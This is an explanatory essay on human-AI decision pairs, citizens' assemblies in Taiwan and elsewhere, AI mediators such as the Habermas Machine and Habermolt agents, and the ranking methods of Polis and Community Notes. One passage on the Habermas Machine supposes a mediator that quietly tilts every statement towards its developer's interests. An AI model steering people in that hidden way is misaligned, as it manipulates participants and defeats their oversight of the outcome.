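*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides a framework that helps explain the pattern. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, a doctor diagnoses 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right about 72 patients, only the AI about 18, only the doctor about 8, and neither about 2. The doctor accepts the diagnosis when they agree, so her choices affect the result only in the 26 disagreements. If she overrules the AI in half of them, she corrects 4 of its mistakes and introduces 9 of her own.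 Together they diagnose 85 patients correctly, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' averages.

For the pair to beat the AI alone, the doctor has to know when to overrule it. If she overruled it for 6 of the 8 patients where only she was right, and for just 3 of the 18 where only the AI was right, the pair would score 93. This gets harder as the AI improves. If it were right about 99 patients, she could expect to correct fewer than one mistake and would have about 20 chances to introduce one. Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap" in seven clinical datasets, in which people correct an AI system less when it is much stronger than they are.

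The division of work seems to matter too. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways that could explain this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, combining people with AI tended to improve performance on creative tasks and reduce it on decisions. The combinations also tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the stronger one.

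Average accuracy can understate the value of a human checker, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. In the example where the doctor corrects 4 mistakes and introduces 9, her involvement lowers the score by 5. But if each mistake she corrects would have killed a patient, and each one she introduces only leads to an unnecessary test, the hospital should keep her in the process.

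## Citizens' assemblies and AI systems that mediate discussion

Questions such as whether social networks should have to reveal their algorithms, or how fast companies should develop more powerful AI, depend partly on what people value. Nobody can check the answers later the way a hospital can check its diagnoses, so reformers look for a procedure that people have good reason to trust. One candidate is the *citizens' assembly*, a group drawn by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning.

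### How an assembly works

Organisers start by inviting far more people than they need. In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on how large internet platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means keeping online information accurate and honest about its source. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages at random and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1 per cent, according to its *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

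People who accept such an invitation differ from people who ignore it, so organisers hold a second lottery with quotas. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 700 of them have degrees, compared with only 40 per cent of the population. The organisers draw 40 members from the 700 graduates and 60 from the other 300 volunteers. A volunteer without a degree then has a 20 per cent chance of a seat, and a graduate just under 6 per cent. The assembly ends up with the same share of graduates as the population, but it still includes only people who volunteered.

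Taiwan's ministry matched its sample to the population by age, gender and region. It also wanted about half the participants to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, but an online meeting about AI was unlikely to attract many people who rarely use a computer, and the actual share was 93 per cent. Only 12 per cent had no college education.

The members then study the subject. In Taiwan, seven scholars advised on a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal. On the day, 447 people joined video discussions in groups of about ten. Software managed speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group chose questions for a panel of eight experts. The event took one afternoon, whereas many assemblies meet over several weekends.

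Members of a citizens' assembly usually finish by drafting recommendations and voting on them. Taiwan's event used a related method, *deliberative polling*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussion, and the organisers report what changed. This spares participants the pressure to agree on a text, but gives officials more freedom to interpret the results.

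Few assemblies have legal power. The authority that convenes one may promise nothing, or it may promise to respond publicly to each recommendation or to hold a referendum on it.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that democratic procedures struggle to achieve equality (everyone's voice counts the same), mass participation and careful deliberation at the same time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-offs. A mass vote is equal and open to everyone, but voters don't have to think hard about the question. Anyone can join an online forum and argue at length, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly achieves equality and deliberation by limiting participation to a small number of people.

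Time is the main obstacle. If each of a town's 10,000 residents spoke for five minutes, the meeting would last 833 hours.

Choosing members by lot is a reasonable compromise, because the people left out had a chance of selection and the members resemble them in some ways. But members become less like the public as they learn about the question, and after hearing the evidence they may reach a view that most of the public rejects. A government then has to choose between what people think and what they might think if they had studied the question, and choosing members by lot doesn't settle which it should follow.

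### Do people change their minds, and does anyone act on it?

The Taiwanese participants changed their minds most about a proposal to make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 83% | 56% |
| Platforms should show users how to spot AI-made content | 92% | 83% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90% | 84% |
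| Government should impose heavy fines for harmful misuse of AI | 90% | 86% |
| Platforms should detect AI-made content | 86% | 89% |

Participants also became more likely to see both benefits and harms from AI. The share who thought it had a good effect on their daily lives rose by 9 percentage points, and the share who thought it had a bad effect rose by 19. Their average score on a short quiz rose by about half a question.

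These figures show that opinions moved, but not why. The ministry compared participants' opinions only with their own earlier ones, so the discussion, the handbook and the experts could each have caused the 27-point fall. A handbook that made the case against disclosure more vividly than the case for it might have had the same effect, which gives whoever writes the handbook a good deal of power. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a study of deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, used a better design, with control groups that answered the final survey without taking part in the event. This helps to separate the event's effect from the effects of the news and of answering the same questions twice.

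*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites work by Fishkin in which about 70 per cent of participants changed their views when they believed their voice mattered. A change of view is not necessarily an improvement, and on questions of value it is hard to say what an improvement would be.

Governments vary a lot in whether they adopt assemblies' recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government put the proposal to a referendum in 2018, and voters approved it by about two to one. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some of them, and his government weakened others. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warns that online participation can generate a lot of activity without real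 influence unless institutions commit to acting on it.

Even successful consultations can be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

### What happened in Taiwan

Supporters of deliberation often present Taiwan as a case where a government acted quickly. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has described a citizens' assembly there in several talks as a response to deepfake scams, which used faked videos of famous people in advertisements. In Tang's account, the participants discussed requiring digital signatures for advertisers, making platforms liable for investment scams, and slowing connections to TikTok if it refused the liability rules. Tang says that more than 85 per cent were happy with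 the resulting package, that the rest could live with it, and that it therefore became law.

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act passed in July 2024, four months after the assembly. According to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, the act requires large platforms to verify who places and pays for an advertisement, label AI-generated likenesses of people, and remove or block suspected scams within 24 hours of learning about them. A platform that doesn't comply may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines go up to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), and for serious violations the government can restrict a platform's traffic. In May 2025, the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over two Facebook advertisements that didn't disclose who was behind them.

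The ministry's own report makes a weaker claim about the assembly's influence. None of the assembly's four discussion topics was about advertising or fraud. The report gives the level of support for each proposal separately, with several at around 85 per cent, and says the results correspond to a draft anti-fraud bill from the cabinet. The participants' support for labels and heavy fines matches the act, but they also leaned towards giving every user an anonymous digital identity, which is rather different from requiring advertisers to identify themselves.

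The government had other reasons to act. *Too good to be true* (Li, 2024) reported in April that Taiwan had already made platforms jointly liable for some kinds of scam. The cabinet's bills also included prison sentences of three to ten years for severe fraud, according to the Taipei Times' *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*, but sentencing was not on the assembly's agenda.

Scam advertisements fell sharply. Tang says impersonation scams fell by more than 94 per cent within a year of the law taking effect. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an assessment from DKI APCSS, a US defence research centre, reports that scam advertisements fell from 77,000 a week to fewer than 900, but credits a detection tool that formed part of a much wider anti-fraud programme. Scammers are still placing advertisements, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million of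 them in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, which is nearly 90,000 a week. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 the legislature urged the ministry to supervise advertising platforms more strictly.

The assembly probably helped by showing quickly that strict rules had broad support, which is useful to a minister facing powerful companies. But the ministry that convened it already wanted to act and had a law under way within weeks, so the case is weak evidence about what an assembly can do when a government is reluctant.

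### An assembly to set the pace of AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants citizens' assemblies to take on the much harder problem of governing AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for this. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposes that a global assembly help slow the development of the most powerful models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed publicly that the pace should ease, but neither company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the United States or China.

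Landemore and Tang compare this to a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after he stops trusting the others to stay.

Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down. A country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, its expected payoff from slowing down is 4*q*, so it will slow down if *q* is above 75 per cent. Trustworthy inspections could raise *q* past that point without a world government to force compliance.

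The conclusion depends on racing alone being worth less than a shared slowdown. If racing while the other side holds back were worth 6 instead of 3, a country would expect 3 + 3*q* from racing, which exceeds 4*q* for every possible *q*. Trust alone would then not lead it to slow down, though inspections could still help if each side could respond to cheating by speeding up again. President Trump seems to see the situation this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Landemore and Tang reply that an unsafe lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether that persuades a government depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

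Landemore and Tang think the hunters need verification and a witness whom all sides believe in order to trust one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

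One objection is that nobody has given such an assembly a mandate. A few hundred people chosen by lot would affect billions who never voted for them and can't vote them out. In her August essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that an early version would have limited legitimacy, but points out that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But those corrections took a very long time, and she argues for acting now because there may be only a few years.

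The August plan has three stages. AI chatbots would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations. The plan relies on AI companies to run the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with the September essay's call for independence from them. Landemore also acknowledges that AI models compress the world's moral diversity and can have more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed.

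The second problem is that members of the public lack the expertise to inspect a model themselves, and some of the evidence about its dangers may be too sensitive to show them. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tasks that avoid much of this difficulty. An assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. By the same logic, it could decide how much risk justifies a pause and leave measuring that risk to evaluators.

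Enforcement is the hardest problem. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She concedes that many signatories violate it daily. She would deny joint safety research and favourable chip deals to countries that refuse to take part. This might work on a country that needs foreign chips, but it would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

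Hendrix reports five national US polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, yet the Trump administration has so far rejected a slowdown. A citizens' assembly could give a more detailed answer than a poll, but it would face the same administration, and other people would have to keep up the pressure after it disbanded. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the field's focus on short-lived assemblies and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how democracies behave.

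### The Habermas Machine

A global assembly would also face Fishkin's trilemma, which is one reason for the interest in AI mediators. Google DeepMind built the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach understanding by exchanging reasons. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested the system with small groups in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talked to one another directly.

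1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on that person's paragraph.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best candidates, which the participants then rank themselves.
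5. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and rank revised versions.
6. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements two at a time. Suppose five people rank three statements as follows.

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
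|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

Only one person likes B best, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins. Under this rule, statements that most people can accept tend to beat statements that some people love.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Among seven people, A might beat B by 5 to 2 and B might beat C by 5 to 2, while C beats A by 4 to 3. The method then compares chains of wins, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A's chain to C through B consists of two 5–2 wins, so it is stronger than C's direct 4–3 win over A. A's 5–2 win over B is also stronger than B's chain to A through C, which includes the 4–3 win, so A wins.

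The study involved 5,734 participants. According to Zaghouani, just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The AI's advantage in speed was much larger than this modest advantage in quality, since it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

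Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only reading one another's opinions. The researchers repeated the exercise with a demographically representative British sample, and again opinions in different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. This consistency supports the target claim, because a process that gave unrelated answers each time would be a poor way to decide what AI models should do.

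The system's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would count for about a fifth. After the critiques, the revised statements gave minorities more than their share, which one might not expect from a system that looks for agreement. This may be a sensible way to protect minorities, or it may reward people for complaining, and the finding alone doesn't show which.

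### Could it work for thousands of people?

In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues consider how to use the system with much larger groups. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could inspect the statements at each level, which would be harder if a model read all thousand opinions at once. However, minority views could be lost in the process. If one person at each table had the same unusual objection and every table's statement left it out, the final statement would omit an objection shared by 100 people.

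Larger groups also make the mediator harder to check. Tessler and colleagues worry that it might produce bland statements, or base them on opinions nobody expressed. Most of the system's success came from the simulated election, which depends on accurately predicting what each person would prefer. The predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or whose views were rare in the training data. One proposed remedy is to let participants see and correct the predictions about them.

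Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the system would remove the contribution, rewrite the clause and check whether it changed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The design has no results yet.

AI mediation depends on somebody being able to align the mediator. If the mediator leaned slightly towards its developer's interests in every discussion, readers of any single statement would be unlikely to notice. AI mediation may help people choose what other models should be aligned to, but because it needs an aligned model itself, it is poor support for the claim that collective intelligence can replace aligning individual systems.

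### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think that using the Habermas Machine isn't deliberation at all. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the machine turns deliberation into a search for wording that people will endorse. People who write to a machine alone don't have to face anyone they disagree with. Sætra thinks much of the benefit of deliberation comes from facing disagreement, because it reveals the values behind a dispute and can build trust and empathy. He objects that the 2024 study measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect one another more. He also worries that people will examine a statement less carefully if they think a machine must be neutral.

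Habermas himself may side with the critics. Zaghouani summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves.

Tessler and colleagues accept that their method loses some of the trust and empathy that can develop face to face, but they reply that people may be franker when they contribute privately. In surveys after the experiment, participants often reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. They argue that whether a good proposal requires personal contact is an open empirical question, and that the answer may differ between drafting a policy and reconciling two hostile communities. They also point out that small face-to-face meetings leave many people out.

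Critics are right that endorsement is a poor measure of deliberation. If one neighbour wants a road closed and another wants it open, both might endorse a statement that "traffic policy should balance everyone's needs" without settling whether to close it. But this is mainly an objection to using the AI mediator by itself. A human facilitator could use its statements as drafts for a group to argue over.

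AI can also support conversation without steering people towards agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial in which an assistant suggested rephrasings of messages during divisive political conversations. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed. Sætra would presumably count this as a success, although a measure of agreement alone would have shown no progress.

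### Sending an AI system in your place

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back later. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove that burden by having an AI agent deliberate for each person. On the public Habermolt website, each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It periodically checks the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The site combines the agents' rankings using the Schulze method to pick a winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them.

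When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They scored how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting users started with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar. Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive either.

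The agents may well have filled gaps in their information with what the underlying model tends to write. The comparison is inconclusive because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview about a subject may have more distinctive views on it. But if this explanation is right, a discussion among a thousand such agents would contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

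Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using opinions from ten discussions. Two AI judges scored each statement on how well it represented the agents' users, compared with a simple summary written by one model, and on how easily a policymaker could act on it. The table shows the method that did best on each measure.

| Method | Preferred to the simple summary: GPT judge | Preferred to the simple summary: Claude judge | Ease of acting on it (1–5): GPT judge | Ease of acting on it (1–5): Claude judge |
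|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade representativeness against usability, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. This is plausible, and it fits the critics' suspicion that broad agreement favours vague language. But the GPT judge's scores support the conclusion much more strongly than the Claude judge's, which show a far more usable statement with only a small loss of representativeness. The researchers did not ask users which statement represented them.

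Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. It also wasn't clear from a revision whether the agent had made a mistake or the user had changed their mind. Correcting an agent's notes affected its future contributions, but the user had to find and change each earlier one separately, so a very active agent could leave its user with many old mistakes to fix.

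Even a perfectly accurate agent would miss the changes of mind that deliberation often produces in people. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their users are absent for most of the discussion and may never go through that change. At Taiwan's assembly, participants' support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 per cent in the morning to 56 per cent by the evening. If accurate agents had attended instead and reported only what their users believed that morning, they would have recorded 83 per cent support.

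## Finding agreement across divided groups

The Habermas Machine has a language model write statements until a group can accept one. A simpler approach is to let people write their own statements, then rank them by the support they get across groups that usually disagree rather than by total support. This kind of ranking is called *bridging*. The best-known examples are Polis, an online consultation tool, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts on the social network X. People have used both for years and much of the data is public, so there is more evidence about bridging than about most proposals for collective judgement.

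### How Polis ranks statements

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to map the opinions of large groups. An organiser picks a topic and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. Software draws the map and ranks the statements in four steps.

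1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with that statement's average.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions, which turns each participant into a point on a map. People who voted alike end up close together.
3. It sorts the points into between two and five groups.
4. It estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates to get the statement's score.

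The score is therefore a product over all the groups:

score = Π (1 + agreements in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with a single vote from looking unanimous. Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people votes on two statements.

| | Agreements in group 1 | Agreements in group 2 | Total | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 100 | 40 | 140 | 101/102 × 41/102 = 0.40 |
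| Statement B | 68 | 66 | 134 | 69/102 × 67/102 = 0.44 |

Statement A has more supporters, but statement B ranks higher because most of the second group don't agree with A. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that this ranking method guards against a "tyranny of the majority". Even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

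When groups differ in size, multiplying their approval rates can favour a statement that most of the larger group don't support over one that a majority of each group supports. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one group of 70 people and another of 30. One statement has 42 supporters in the large group and 18 in the small one, or 60 per cent of each. Another has 30 supporters in each, which is 43 per cent of the large group and all of the small one. Without the added 1 and 2, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.43, so Polis ranks the second higher. Remesh, a similar platform, ranks statements by their lowest approval rate in any group, so it would rank the first higher.

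### Uber in Taiwan

Taiwan was the first country to use Polis at national scale, through a consultation process called vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* dates the first consultation, on how to regulate Uber, to August 2015, nearly nine years before the assembly on AI and online information. Staff from the responsible government agencies had to take part, so participants had some reason to expect a response.

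The introduction to the consultation, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked whether UberX drivers should follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. It said the aim was to find what people with different positions had in common, rather than to count how many held each position. According to a post by Audrey Tang excerpted in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, participants first formed four groups, which soon merged into two. One of the two wanted Taipei's city government to cancel Uber's company registration. Even so, the consultation found nine points with broad support within three weeks, Tang told Japanese legislators in a talk published by SayIt (2025).

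The eventual outcome was a compromise. Tang says Uber became a registered taxi fleet that doesn't undercut metered fares, while ordinary taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high. The same law lets care workers in rural areas form co-operatives that carry passengers for extra income.

But the compromise took much longer than three weeks. In May 2019, Uber said it was still "extremely disappointed" with the transport ministry over a new rule. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times that month complained that the legislature had passed the world's harshest penalty for carrying passengers illegally. Polis may have helped identify terms both sides could accept, but Uber also faced a government that could fine it heavily.

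### What evaluations of Polis have found

The largest evaluation suggests Polis results depend a good deal on choices that participants never see. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began, and they rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted. In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of those available. The software chose which statements people saw, and for most of Polis's recent history it has strongly favoured those that earlier voters agreed with.

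The groups are also less reliable than they look. The software always reports at least two, so it divides participants even when they broadly agree. It also updates its previous grouping as votes arrive, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groupings are better. But the score multiplies across groups, so a different grouping can produce a different winner, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges.

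Blair and colleagues propose a score that uses many groupings of participants instead of one. Each statement divides participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and the method averages a statement's score across all these divisions. One version amounts to adding up, for every pair of people who support a statement, how often the two disagree about other statements. In tests on real votes, the method's rankings changed less than Polis's when some votes were missing.

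One complaint is that Polis doesn't produce consensus at all, and a better score would not answer it. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial because the statements in the "consensus" had no substantive connection to one another. Connor argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" by having people vote on isolated statements without discussing them. In *Criticisms of the Methodology*, the Computational Democracy Project concedes that observers have reasonably asked whether the tool is for surveying people or developing consensus.

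The evidence better supports treating Polis as a survey. Passengers and taxi drivers can endorse the same statement without settling their dispute, as can people who endorse a Habermas Machine statement, though the shared statement gives negotiators a useful place to start. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which people felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from *social choice*, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences, than by the Polis summary.

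### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Nobody tells the system which side a rater is on. It works this out from past ratings, by fitting a model that predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

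predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, and i_u, the rater's intercept, measures how lenient the rater is. The viewpoint scores f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the note's intercept, i_n, as helpfulness beyond what raters' viewpoints and leniency explain.

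Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint score of −0.5 and 20 have a score of 0.5. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.3.

| | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Overall average | Note's viewpoint score | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| Note 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | −0.1 | 0.45 |

Note 1 has the higher average because most of the raters are on its side. The model breaks down the perfect rating from those 80 as 0.3 + 0.3 + (−0.5 × −0.8). The last term, 0.4, is support that the model attributes to a shared viewpoint, and it doesn't count towards publication. X would publish only note 2, because a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40, a threshold that dates back to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022). Further checks can block a note with a high intercept, but they can't get one published if its intercept is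 too low. The method also works outside fact-checking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied it to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

The table leaves out a penalty that pulls every intercept towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting each note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's true intercept is *q* and it has *k* ratings, the system estimates the intercept as roughly *q* × *k*/(*k* + 9). A note with a true intercept of 0.6 then needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with 0.5 needs 36. The penalty keeps the system from publishing a note because a few early raters happened to like it, but it also delays good notes.

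### Accuracy, speed and reach

Notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, a subject where researchers have checked them closely. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system at X's parent company, cites a study that found 97 per cent of the vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. It also cites one estimate that reposts fall by 46 per cent after a note appears, and another that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent.

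But notes usually arrive late. Laprevotte reports that they appear on average 26 hours after the post, and cites research showing that roughly 80 per cent of a post's engagement happens before a note becomes visible. If a note halved the remaining 20 per cent, it would reduce total engagement by only about 10 per cent.

X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, and Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes about 6 per cent. Few of the rest have been rejected. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that, in data from January 2025, 4 per cent of notes had the status "not helpful", while 88 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every other main check and found that a third had good enough ratings but not enough of them.

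Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its ratings is at least as strong, on eight measures, as it was for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of about 857,000 notes, this rule published nearly 36,000 that X had not. Raters sampled from the population graded these about as highly as the notes that only X's system published. The rule missed about a quarter of the notes that X published. When both systems published a note, the new rule was typically less than an hour faster, so it would increase the number of notes more than it would reduce delays.

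### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though people still do all the rating. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes had risen by 86 per cent a year later. Most of the AI notes come from X's own program, the Community Writer, which uses the company's Grok models. In June 2026, it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X published.

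The Community Writer used only 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings, partly because it predicts which notes will succeed and deletes those that start badly, sometimes after three ratings. Volunteers' time is limited, so a large number of weak AI notes could delay good ones even further. The program is also fairly quick, proposing the first note on 60 per cent of posts where another writer also proposed one. But it responds to signs that users doubt a post, and the median post was already three hours old when it reached the largest list the program draws on.

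An outside test supports the claim that AI can write notes that people on opposing sides like. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more positively. The AI and human notes went up at different times, which makes it harder to compare how many of each X published.

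People are still needed to write notes. Among posts with a published note, 30 per cent had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues say that people often do well on fast-moving or subtle topics. Another 42 per cent had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied, but some of those posts may never have attracted a human writer.

### What agreement can miss

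In terms of the jury theorem, bridging discounts mistakes shared by one side, but not those made by both. If people on both sides believe a myth, they may approve a note that repeats it. Bridging may also prevent a correct note on a bitterly contested subject from ever appearing. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 27 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7 per cent of those about immigration and 6 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes on contested subjects may be worse on average, which would explain some of the difference.

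Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, say the rule is meant to make it more likely that people with different points of view will find the published notes helpful. This is a weaker claim than saying the notes are true. Helpfulness across viewpoints is a reasonable aim for a note under a post, but it would be a poor test of a scientific claim or of whether an AI model is safe to release.

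Bridging also protects only the groups that the software identifies. Suppose Polis finds two groups of 500, and each includes 50 members of the same minority, such as wheelchair users in a debate about transport. All 100 reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 451/502 × 451/502, or 0.81, far higher than either statement scored in the earlier example. Blair and colleagues' method would detect the problem on any division that separates the minority from everyone else, but it averages over all divisions, so one bad result among many would make little difference.

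Community Notes has a similar weakness because it places everyone on a single line that roughly matches the political left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its model to 213 million ratings and found a second line of division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. On ratings not used to fit the model, adding the second line reduced prediction errors by 6 per cent, and adding a third reduced them by only another 0.3 per cent.

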